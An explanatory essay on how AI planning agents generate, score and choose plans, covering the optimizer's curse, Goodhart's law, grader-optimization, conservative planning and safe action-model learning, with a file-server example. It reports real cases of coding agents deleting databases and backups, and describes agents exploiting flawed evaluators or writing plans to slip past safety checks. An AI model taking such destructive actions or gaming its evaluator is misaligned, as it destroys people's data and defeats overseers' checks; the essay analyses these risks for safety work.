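# How many plans an AI agent should consider, where they come from and how it chooses

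## How an agent proposes, scores and chooses plans

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to bring about some result, and planning means choosing those actions in advance. A planning agent typically produces several candidate plans, scores each one and carries out one of them. The score is only an estimate, so a harmful plan can score highly, and a wider search is more likely to find such a plan. Some AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether an agent should compare a few candidates instead of searching as widely as it can. The answer depends heavily on where the candidates come from and how the agent chooses among them.

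### A full file server

Suppose a company's file servers are nearly full, and an agent with administrator's rights must free two terabytes. A *plan* is a sequence of actions the agent could carry out, together with the result it expects. For example, the agent could find the temporary folders, check that no program is using the files, and delete them, expecting to gain 2.1 terabytes. The *generator* is whatever produces the plans. It could be a library of earlier clean-ups, a rule that filters out forbidden commands, or a language model that writes a new plan on request. The *candidate set* is the plans that the agent goes on to score.

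An *evaluator* (sometimes called a grader) then gives each candidate a number, the *proxy score*, which stands in for how good the plan really is. The *selection rule* determines which of the scored candidates the agent carries out. The simplest rule is to choose the plan with the highest score.

In this example, the evaluator awards points for space freed and for speed, and subtracts points for every deleted file that an employee has opened in the past month. This works well enough for ordinary clean-ups, but nobody opens a backup until something has gone wrong, so a plan loses no points for deleting the backups. The numbers in the table are invented, and "true value" means the score that the company's administrators would give a plan if they knew all its consequences.

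| Plan | Expected result | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 2.1 TB free within an hour | 72 | 66 |
| Compress old logs | 2.0 TB free by morning | 65 | 70 |
| Delete the only backups | 6 TB free within minutes | 96 | −1,000 |

The evaluator ranks deleting the temporary files above compressing the logs, although compressing the logs is slightly better. If those were the only two candidates, this mistake would leave the company four points worse off, and probably nobody would notice. But the evaluator's score for the backups plan is more than a thousand points too high, and the highest-score rule selects that plan. In this example, one in 10,000 plans drawn from the generator is harmful but scores very well, so most sets of three contain no such plan, but the rule selects one when it does appear.

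Agents have destroyed backups in practice. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms, along with its recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider. By the agent's later account, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss, in which the clean-up step of a safety test reused a variable name and erased a developer's files. Both deletions were mistakes, and in neither report had an evaluator compared the deletion with alternatives and ranked it first. The two cases therefore make the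 example's harmful plan believable, but they aren't evidence about how many candidates an agent should compare.

### Why no agent searches every plan

An idealised rational agent considers every possible plan. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the simplest model of optimization as arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. The most ambitious version of arg max is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, so no machine could run it exactly.

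Even much simpler agents can have too many possible plans to score them all. If the file-server agent has ten possible actions at each step and a plan runs to twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years, and a real server accepts far more than ten commands. Some problems have enough structure for an algorithm to find the top-scoring plan without listing the others, as route planners do, but open-ended work on a company's servers has little such structure.

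A second obstacle would remain even with faster hardware. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, and therefore smaller than that world, so it cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of it. The file-server agent cannot work out what every employee will need next month, so its score for even a single plan is a guess about consequences.

Every real agent therefore leaves nearly all possible plans unconsidered, and the design question is which plans it should consider. A set of 1,000 candidates covers only one plan in 10¹⁷, so even a set that size covers almost none of them, as does a set of three. Most of the 10²⁰ sequences are useless, such as opening and closing the same folder ten times. If a generator proposes sensible clean-ups, its makers had already narrowed the options a great deal before the agent scored anything. *Selection pressure*,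 meaning how strongly a process favours plans with some property, has to include that earlier narrowing as well as the final comparison.

### The optimizer's curse

An evaluator whose scores are right on average for every plan can still overestimate the plan it ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate comes from a normal distribution centred on that value, with a standard deviation of one. Any one estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. More generally, if three plans are equally good and their scoring errors are independent and normal with standard deviation *s*, the winner's score exceeds its true value by 0.85*s* on average.

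The gap grows with the number of candidates, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate is no higher than v, the probability that the highest of *n* independent estimates is no higher than v is F(v)ⁿ, because all *n* must be. The mean of that distribution is 1.03*s* for four options and 1.54*s* for ten, and the same formula gives 3.24*s* for 1,000. Considering 1,000 options instead of four, 250 times as many, therefore only about triples the gap.

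The curse itself needs neither normal errors nor equal options. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let *w* be the option with the highest estimate, and let *b* be the option that is really best. Then

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because *b* is at least as good as *w*, and the second because *w*'s estimate is at least as high as *b*'s. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the first term, the amount by which the winner falls short of its estimate, averages at least zero.

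The size of the disappointment depends on the options. It is largest when their true values are equal, since even perfect information could not separate the candidates. When the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and at three standard deviations it falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original article, which had printed much smaller ones (0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation) because of a simulation error. Errors that the candidates share also matter less. If the agent misjudges how full the disks are, all its scores move up or down together and the ranking doesn't change.

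An agent can be disappointed by the plan it picks without having chosen badly. If three options are equally good, it loses nothing by picking the one whose score is most inflated. When scoring errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every plan, the highest-scoring plan is still the best bet, and adding a candidate improves the expected result even though it widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value. That gap alone is a reason to distrust the winner's score, but hardly a reason to search less. Considering more plans can hurt when the evaluator judges some kinds of plan much less accurately than others, because a large enough set of badly judged plans will eventually include one whose lucky score beats that of a good plan the evaluator judged correctly.

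A known remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation of how good such plans usually are. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where this works almost perfectly. True values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and each score equals the true value plus or minus 10, with equal probability. A score of 10.5 should be read as a plan worth 0.5 with an error of +10, because a true value near 10 is practically impossible. The difficulty is knowing the distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get them. A prior built from the company's earlier clean-ups would contain nothing about deleting the only backups, the plan for which the correction matters most.

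### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse concerns random error. The economist Charles Goodhart made a broader observation in 1975, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"; *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, combines the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law under a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this account, optimizing a proxy seeks out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value.

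*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and allows only states of the world where the metric reaches some threshold. A file-server agent that chooses the highest-scoring plan applies the same sort of selection pressure.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. The metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. This happens with any inexact metric.

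In *causal* Goodhart, an action improves the metric without changing the condition that the metric normally reflects. If the evaluator scored plans by counting low-disk alerts, a plan that switched off the alerts would get a perfect score without freeing any disk space.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the old link between score and value no longer holds at very high scores. In past clean-ups, freeing more space may have meant a better result, but a plan that frees six terabytes does so by deleting something the company needs.

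*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals, such as a department that labels a rival's project files "temporary" to protect its own archive. The adversary can also be internal. A large and rich enough space of plans will contain some that score well by exploiting the evaluator, and an agent that aims for the high score itself (a design known as grader-optimization) has a motive to find them.

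How much harm follows depends on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that it depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Long tails make the law more likely to hold. The 2025 paper on strong, weak and benign effects extends this work without assuming that goal and error are independent. Normally distributed errors have thin tails, so the figure of 3.24*s* describes a mild case. An evaluator that is nearly always within a few points but wrong by a thousand on one plan in 10,000 is a much worse case.

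A smaller candidate set might weaken some of the four forms. Demski and Garrabrant observe that they begin to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This gives some hope that a weak search will avoid the later ones. The extremal form looks the most promising, because if the generator rarely produces extreme plans, a handful of draws will usually miss them. A small set also shrinks the regressional gap, though for the reasons above this may gain little.

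In the causal form, the number of plans matters only indirectly, because one plan that switches off the alerts is enough to cause the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of evaluators trained to score a model's answers, expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in its experiments. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, an evaluator may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. The study set adversarial effects aside because the models of the time were too weak to produce them, and it warned against extrapolating its results to stronger models. Considering fewer plans helps against adversarial effects only if bad plans enter the pool by accident. If the generator itself is trying to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, all three candidates may be bad plans designed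 to score well.

### The designer's four decisions

The designer of the file-server agent has to choose where candidate plans come from, how many to consider and how the agent selects one. The candidates might come from a log of clean-ups that worked, a list of plans that someone approved in advance, or a trained model that writes new ones. Under *best-of-N*, the agent takes the top-scoring plan among N draws from the generator. A *quantilizer* instead picks at random from some top fraction of the ranking, weighted by how often the generator produces each plan. The designer also needs a test that shows, before the agent can touch real servers, whether the source, number and rule together keep the harmful plan out. If the generator produces that plan once in 10,000 draws, a few hundred trial runs with three candidates each would probably never include it.

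## Whether choosing among a few plans reduces risk

An agent that considers three plans will almost never see the one in 10,000 that deletes the only backups, but an agent that considered every plan would. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues against building agents that search all plans for the highest score, and observes that people don't plan that way. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, called the warning important but denied that comparing only two or three plans makes an agent safe in itself, because something must first produce those plans.

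Shah is right about this. In the file-server example, the chance that a set of three plans includes a harmful one can be 0.03% or 26%, depending on what happened before the agent compared them.

### Why a search of every plan goes wrong

Turner's example is an AI whose makers want it to produce an enormous number of diamonds. One part of the system proposes plans, and an evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. If the system searches every plan for the highest score, the evaluator must be right about all of them, including the most misleading ones. Being right about nearly all of them isn't enough, because if the evaluator gives the highest score to a bad plan, the search will return that plan however rare it is. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator able to withstand an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator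 is reasonably smarter than the planner. These are personal estimates, not based on experiments.

He also objects that such a design works against itself, because the makers try to build an evaluator that is hard to fool while the planner searches for whatever will fool it. He thinks it far wiser to "close off large parts of the search space" and let the agent decide which plans to think about next, and for how long. An agent that wants diamonds and can predict its own reasoning has a motive to do this, because it can foresee that scoring every plan would lead it to one that fools its evaluator and yields few diamonds. Likewise, a file-server agent that wanted the company's data to survive would have no reason to list every destructive command to see how each one scores.

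An agent that follows this advice and searches less might lose out to a rival that searches everything. Turner answers that exhaustive search wastes computation, since much of the computation goes to plans that the agent then has to defend itself against. That seems fair for exhaustive search, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that considers 1,000 plans would outperform one that considers three.

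The argument is convincing for an agent that searches every plan, but no real agent can do that. How far it applies in practice depends on how likely the agent is to reach its evaluator's worst errors. Shah made the related point that a flawed evaluator can be good enough if the agent can't exploit its flaws. The file-server evaluator's mistake about the backups would affect about three tasks in 10,000 if the agent chose among three random draws from the generator, and every task if it searched every plan. This advantage of a small candidate set depends on the draws being random.

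### What the agent is trying to achieve

Turner describes someone who considers a few plans, judges by gut feeling how good each one seems and chooses the best. He says this person is not a grader-optimizer, even though they use an evaluator. In grader-optimization, the prospect of a high score motivates the planning. The person in his example wants a good outcome and uses the scores to help find one.

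Rewarding a system during training doesn't necessarily make it a grader-optimizer, because rewards can shape what a system does without becoming its goal. A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to tamper with a physical device. For example, it could aim for the score that Albert Einstein would give a plan if he thought about it for a while. It couldn't tamper with Einstein, but it could look for a plan that he would wrongly rate highly.

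Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. Only the second child gains anything by deceiving her. The first can still make mistakes, and Turner accepts that someone who controlled what he saw could mislead him, but this child isn't looking for ways to be misled. Whether anyone could reliably give an AI the first child's motive is a separate question.

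An agent's motive and the number of plans it compares can vary independently. If the file-server agent is a grader-optimizer and its designer limits it to three plans, it could still write three that each exploit a different weakness in the evaluator: one deletes the backups, one deletes archives that nobody has opened lately, and one moves files to a disk that the evaluator doesn't count. An agent that wants the data to survive could compare a thousand schedules for compressing logs and do no harm with any of them.

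So the person who consults their gut is safer largely because of what they want and which plans occur to them. Turner has said that he usually considers at most three plans in a planning session, and that most of the planning happens in the mental models and habits that suggest them. This is a plausible account of how people plan, but it also means that counting only those three plans leaves out most of the process, which is close to Shah's objection.

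### The exception for approved plans

Turner accepts that choosing the highest-scoring plan is sometimes safe. A reader proposed an evaluator that gives one point for sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in an extremely specific way, and zero for every other plan. An agent that searched all plans for the highest score would then do exactly what its makers intended. Turner agreed, and wrote that the optimizer's curse can't hurt makers who just whitelist a few plans they want, because the scoring rule involves no judgement that a clever plan could exploit.

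The same holds for the company's servers. If the administrators have approved 20 exact scripts and all 20 are harmless, the agent can compare them all without any risk of choosing a harmful one. That would also be true of 20,000 such scripts. Considering more plans raises the risk only when the extra plans might be harmful.

Turner thinks this protection disappears when people want an outcome that they couldn't have brought about themselves. They can't list the plan in advance, so they need a general rule for judging outcomes, and a general rule has errors that a search can find. His "current guess" is that nobody knows how to design an agent that searches real-world plans for the highest score and picks one that does what its makers wanted but that they couldn't have specified. He applies this even to picking five flowers. People know what that means, but an agent that aims for a favorable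 judgment from them may find a plan that gets one without picking any flowers.

This seems right for open-ended work, or at least there is no obvious counterexample. It is too strong for narrower work, where some results are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an agent might discover a way to compress the company's logs that no administrator could have devised. An administrator could still test it by unpacking the files and comparing every byte with the original. That test is very hard to fool, as long as the method can only compress files and can't affect anything else on the server.

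A similar restriction explains why some very wide searches are harmless. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a very impressive reasoner that considers only sequences of board positions, not states of the physical world. No board position includes a deleted backup, however many the program examines. Turner likewise expects the problem of misleading inputs to be fairly mild when an agent chooses from a small set of possible actions. He expects it to return once an action can be three paragraphs of English, which leaves plenty of room to manipulate a reader. A plan that can include any command an administrator might type leaves at least as much room.

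### Where the two or three plans come from

Shah started from the premise that any useful AI system must select its plans very strongly, however it reasons internally. Suppose, generously, that 10¹² of the file-server agent's 10²⁰ possible plans are competent clean-ups. A generator that reliably proposes competent clean-ups has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 100 million before the evaluator scores any plans. Choosing the best of three proposals narrows them by a further factor of three.

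Nearly all the selection pressure therefore comes from how the generator was trained. That pressure mostly helps if developers trained the generator on clean-ups that experienced administrators considered good, but it favours whatever the evaluator overrates if they trained it to produce plans with high proxy scores. In both cases, a reviewer would see the same final step, in which the agent compares three plans.

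This is why Shah said that considering two or three plans doesn't inherently make an agent safer. The plans are presumably not random, so one has to ask how the agent came up with them. He allowed that further arguments for safety could be made at that point, and there are at least four worth considering:

- The plans might closely resemble ones that people have already tried, so that their consequences are familiar. This helps with routine clean-ups, but less with a task that has no precedent.
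- They might all come from a set that someone has judged safe. The designer then has to explain how anyone identified that set, and why the generator stays inside it.
- The agent's own values might steer it away from harmful plans. The designer would need evidence that the agent has the right values, and a slightly wrong value could itself steer the agent towards harm.
- Nothing might have selected the plans strongly in any direction, so that a harmful one would turn up only by chance.

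The last of these four arguments comes closest to the intuition that considering only a few plans is safe. It is believable for an ordinary clean-up, where a competent generator might produce a workable plan on its first attempt. It is much less believable for a task that most competent people would fail, because a plan that succeeds at such a task must have come from a lot of searching or training. All four arguments are about the generator or the agent rather than the number three, and each could be true of an agent that compares 3,000 plans.

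### Three random plans and three shortlisted plans

Suppose first that the file-server agent draws three plans at random from its generator and compares them. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, so the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Now suppose that the agent drafts 3,000 plans, ranks them by proxy score, discards all but the top three and then compares those. An administrator who looks at the candidate set still sees three plans. But harmful plans of this kind score extremely well, so one of them will reach the shortlist whenever at least one is among the drafts. The chance of that is

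1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The risk is more than 800 times as high, although the candidate set is the same size. The table adds two variations.

| How the three plans arise | Plans drafted for the task | Chance that at least one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Three random draws | 3 | 0.03% |
| Three taken at random from a larger pool | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| The top three of that pool by proxy score | 3,000 | 26% |
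| Three draws from a generator trained to imitate the winners of such pools | 3 | 59% |

Drafting many plans is dangerous when the agent then keeps the ones that a flawed score ranks highest. The second row shows that drafting 3,000 plans adds no danger if the agent picks three without looking at their scores, because this is equivalent to drafting only three.

Choosing a shortlist of three from 3,000 drafts increases risk only if harmful drafts are selected more often than the overall rate of one in 1,000. If they are always selected, the average number of harmful plans on the shortlist rises a thousandfold compared with three random draws, from 0.0003 to 0.3. Even if only a tenth of them are selected, the chance of finding one on the shortlist is about 3%, a hundred times the risk with random draws. A score that ranked harmful plans below ordinary ones would make the shortlist safer than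 random draws. A wide search can therefore reduce risk if the evaluator is reliable about the plans that matter most, but the evaluator in this example is wrong about those plans.

In the fourth row, the search happens during the generator's training instead of during the task. If the developers repeatedly drafted 3,000 plans, kept the highest-scoring one each time and trained a new generator to imitate the winners, about 26% of those winners would be harmful. A generator that imitated them perfectly would produce harmful plans at the same rate, so the chance of at least one harmful plan among three draws would be 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. Limiting how many plans the agent drafts would not prevent this, because the agent drafts only three and the selection took place before anyone installed it.

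Being less selective at the last step doesn't remove the risk either. Suppose the agent shortlists the three highest-scoring plans out of 3,000 and then picks one of the three at random. It would still carry out a harmful plan in about 10% of tasks, compared with 0.01% if it drew a single plan at random from the original generator. The random pick adds no selection pressure, so the whole increase comes from the shortlisting.

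All these figures assume that the drafts are independent and that the 1 in 10,000 rate stays fixed. An agent that revises its drafts to raise their scores breaks both assumptions. If it notices that deleting less-used files improves the score, its next draft may delete more of them, and after several revisions a draft may delete the backups. Writing 3,000 drafts this way could be considerably riskier than drawing 3,000 at random, and even 30 might be enough to produce one that deletes the backups.

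Risk also accumulates with repeated use. An agent that compares three random draws on each of 1,000 tasks makes 3,000 draws, so it too has about a 26% chance of drawing at least one harmful plan. The same may be true of people. Most consider only a few plans at a time, yet across a whole society some still join cults or follow ruinous schemes. The comparison is imperfect because many of them were deliberately deceived, but people also arrive at terrible ideas by honest reasoning. Across millions of small comparisons, a society considers a great many plans, and a widely used AI system would too.

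### When useful plans are dangerous themselves

In the file-server example, the harmful plan is a rare accident among thousands of harmless ones, but some tasks may not be like that. Readers discussed this possibility in comments on *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. One reader suggested that a future language model could plan extremely hard tasks without being a goal-directed agent. People would ask it for thousands of high-level plans, rate them for feasibility, break the best ones into steps and rate them again.

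Another reader replied that this is a fairly small search and might be enough to get good results while avoiding disasters, but saw no strong reason to expect that. If the top 1,000 plans are good enough to outperform people, they might also be good enough to be dangerous. The size of the search alone gives no reason to expect it to find plans that are both powerful and safe.

The clean-up example illustrates this reply if the company needs five terabytes instead of two. Deleting the temporary files and compressing the old logs would together free only 4.1 terabytes. Suppose only two draws in 10,000 reach the target, one that moves finished projects to cheaper storage and one that deletes the only backups. An agent that draws plans until it finds one that works, then carries it out, will delete the backups half the time. It never compares two working plans or needs to score them, because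 it only tests whether each plan frees enough space.

With the original target of two terabytes, the same procedure would be fairly safe. If half of all draws met that target, only one working plan in 5,000 would delete the backups. The generator produces the harmful plan equally often in both versions, but more harmless plans succeed with the two-terabyte target.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* takes this reasoning to its limit. It argues that even a single random plan would probably be lethal if all we knew about it was that it would achieve some hugely ambitious goal. On this view the danger comes from filtering for success, and comparing plans has little to do with it. The argument is hard to test, because nobody can sample from all the plans that would achieve such a goal. Real generators also don't sample evenly from those plans. A model that has learned from human administrators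 will tend to propose what administrators would do, which for most tasks is much better than a random plan that works. The argument therefore has little bearing on routine clean-ups. It matters more as tasks move beyond anything people have done, because the generator then has fewer human plans to copy.

A further reply in the same discussion focused on whether the process that generates the plans is trying to deceive the people who read them. If it isn't, they can add safeguards, such as asking whether each plan is safe. In the file server example, suppose a separate check rejects 99% of harmful plans, and its mistakes are unrelated to the proxy score. Applied to the top three of 3,000 drafts, it would cut the chance that a harmful plan survives from 26% to about 0.3%, which is still ten times the risk of three random draws with no check. If the generator writes its plans to get past the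 check, the 99% figure no longer applies, because it came from plans that weren't designed to do that.

A reviewer who is told that an agent "considers only three plans" learns little beyond how many plans were in the final comparison. The 0.03% figure applies to the file-server agent only if it drafted no other plans and the 1 in 10,000 rate is for the generator after all its training. To check both conditions, the reviewer would need a record of the discarded drafts, the rule for discarding them and the scores the developers used in training. Without that record, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent drafted only three plans or drafted 3,000 and kept the three its evaluator scored highest.

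## Taking candidates from plans that have worked before

A designer who doesn't trust a generator's drafts can restrict the agent to plans that have worked before. The file-server agent would keep a log of past clean-ups and consider only those or new plans that closely resemble them. Shah allowed that this could be a real argument for safety, since the consequences of familiar plans are familiar too. The strength of that argument depends on what counts as resembling a past plan and on what the log recorded.

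### Conservative planning

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a *conservative concept* as a simple rule that fits the known examples and includes as few other cases as possible. In its example, someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers but also includes −1. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits them too and includes far fewer numbers, so it is more conservative. A list of the four confirmed numbers would be narrower still, but it would exclude every new number.

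The entry then applies the idea to a powerful AI that sees five burritos and five other objects, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't exclude poison, because none of the ten objects was poisonous. The AI's makers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the bad examples, but the AI might then use ricin, and after that radioactive iodine. A rule that allows only burritos very similar to the five good ones should exclude all three poisons, even if nobody thought of them. Precedent is appealing on the file server for the same reason, because administrators can't list every destructive command in advance.

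A *conservative plan* extends this from the result to the steps. To make burritos, the AI buys ingredients and cooks them, as people do, instead of building a nanomachine to assemble them. The agent can either avoid unusual steps altogether or plan freely and flag each unusual step for a person to check before it acts. If the best way to free two terabytes of storage involves a command that nobody has used before, an agent that avoids unusual steps will never mention it, while one that flags them will show it to an administrator, whose judgement then becomes the safeguard. That works if flags are rare and the administrator understands the command, but much less well at 40 flags a day.

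Both uses still need a good definition of "conservative". Arbital warns that strong optimization will search for any loophole in the definition, because even a narrow concept may include some dangerous cases. If administrators have ever deleted expired backups, deleting backups may count as a familiar step. An agent that searches all familiar plans for the highest score would then find the plan that scores 96. One proposed fix is to treat a plan as unusual if it is the only familiar plan with the special property the agent was searching for. The entry notes that this could become circular, since being chosen makes any plan special.

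### Learning what a command needs

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give an algorithm for using past plans cautiously. Their planner has no description of what its actions do and isn't allowed to experiment. It has only records of successful past runs, which list the facts that held before and after each action.

An action's *preconditions* are the facts that must hold for it to work, and its *effects* are the facts it changes. A fact that was absent on even one successful use can't be a precondition. A fact that held every time might be one, so the method treats it as one. It counts as effects only the changes that appear in the records. If *s* is the state before an action *a* and *s′* the state after it, the learned model is

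pre(a) = ⋂ s and eff(a) = ⋃ (s′ \ s),

taken over every recorded use of *a*. An ordinary planning program then searches for a plan using this model.

Suppose the command "delete backups" needs only that backups exist and that no backup job is running. The log records four facts each time someone uses the command.

| | Backup job | Second copy elsewhere | Disks | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, before | idle | yes | full | present |
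| Run 1, after | idle | yes | roomy | deleted |
| Run 2, before | idle | no | full | present |
| Run 2, after | idle | no | roomy | deleted |

After the first run, the model requires all four facts in the first row, including the second copy. The planner therefore won't use the command on a server with no second copy, even though the command would run there. This means the method misses a solvable task, but it also prevents the loss of the company's data.

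In the second run, an administrator clears a retired test server that had no second copy of its backups. The method keeps only facts that held in every run, so it drops the requirement for a second copy. The planner can then delete the only backups on any server whose disks are full and whose backup job is idle, and prove that the plan will work.

The proof is sound. Every true precondition is among the learned ones, so the command runs wherever the planner uses it. An unnoticed effect can't make the prediction wrong either. If the command also switches off disk alerts, and nobody noticed because the alerts were already off every time it ran, then "alerts off" has become a learned precondition. The planner will therefore use the command only when the alerts are already off, so this effect changes nothing.

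Stern and Juba call a plan safe if it is "guaranteed to achieve the goal without failing". By that definition, the plan to delete the only backups is safe, even though it is harmful. The administrators could add "backups present" to the goal so that the planner rules the plan out, but they would have to think of backups first. The approach in the burrito example was supposed to make such foresight unnecessary.

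The guarantee holds only if the records show every relevant fact, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the commands continue to work as they did before. The basic method also excludes actions whose effects depend on circumstances.

More records don't make the plans any more reliable, but they do let the planner solve more tasks. In the paper's own example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package, takes it to C and unloads it. From that run alone, the planner concludes that driving from B to C requires a package on board, so it can't plan the same trip with an empty truck. Stern and Juba prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will fail on at most a fraction ε of solvable tasks once it has seen

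m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

runs, where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of recorded variables and d the most values any variable can take. New tasks must come from the same distribution as the old ones. With ten commands, 20 yes-or-no variables and both ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 7,900 runs, or roughly 150 years of weekly clean-ups. That number is enough in the worst case, and often far fewer will do.

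The designer also has to decide what the agent does when it finds no plan. If 90% of tasks are solvable and the planner solves 95% of those, it will find no plan for 14.5% of tasks, nearly a third of which are solvable. An agent that then switches to a less cautious planner would give up the guarantee on about one task in seven.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) handles actions with parameters, so an agent can apply what it learns from compressing one folder to others. In all but one of its test domains, a single recorded run was enough to learn the correct model. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) adds quantities such as free disk space, and the improved version of its method can use an action after seeing it once. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers actions whose effects depend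 on the state.

A planner may also be unsure what state it is in. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) has the planner check a plan against a set of likely states instead of only the most likely one. If the most likely state has a probability of 70% and the set covers 95%, the chance that the planner uses an action whose preconditions it never verified falls from 30% to at most 5%. In the paper, an action still counts as safe when its preconditions hold.

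*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separates the two meanings. It adds a counter that goes up whenever a dangerous action occurs under dangerous conditions, and a plan is safe only if it works and the counter stays within a limit. This definition suits the file server better, but someone has to list the dangers first.

### Libraries of hand-written plans

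In an older design, people write the plans. A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent keeps separate records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. It chooses from a library of plans. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) writes each entry as φ[α]ψ, meaning that plan α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes φ, the plan's *context condition*. For example, walking is a reasonable way to reach a place that the agent believes is nearby. Perhaps two or three plans will apply to any one goal and set of beliefs, so the candidate set is small and a reviewer can read every entry in advance.

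Padgham and Singh observe in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* that programmers tend to make context conditions too strict, to ensure that the agent picks the plan they prefer. The other plans are then unavailable as back-ups when the preferred one can't run. The agent can instead learn which plans succeed in which situations. Airiau, Padgham and colleagues tried this in *Incorporating Learning in BDI Agent*, with 17 plans and six yes-or-no facts about the world. They switched off every context condition, and the agent built decision trees from its own successes and failures to estimate how often each plan works in each situation. One version started using those estimates to choose plans after only five to ten trials.

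This kind of learning suits a choice between two ways of compressing logs, where a bad attempt wastes an hour. It is poorly suited to learning when deleting backups is acceptable, because the agent has to delete them in the wrong situations to find out which situations those are. It also judges plans by whether they achieve the stated goal, so when the goal is to free space, deleting backups always counts as a success.

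### Language-model agents that reuse experience

A language-model agent can use precedent more loosely, by storing a record of each finished task and adding the records most similar to a new task to the model's prompt as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one plotted a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*.

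An agent that follows its records will also follow the bad ones. Researchers started agents with the same memory, applied four different storage policies, and compared their success rates.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
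| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. The strict check in the last row represents a person who reviews every result. On a file server, an administrator would have to examine each clean-up closely enough to notice missing backups, not just confirm that the disks have free space.

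To isolate the effect of bad records, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Results improved immediately. Under the two laxer storage policies, the gap between the two runs kept widening because each flawed path in the original run went back into memory and influenced later ones. The value of a memory of past successes also depends on how well the evaluator judges success. Deleting records that had led to poor results raised the network agent's score from 63.3% to 67.7% with a strict evaluator, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model was the evaluator.

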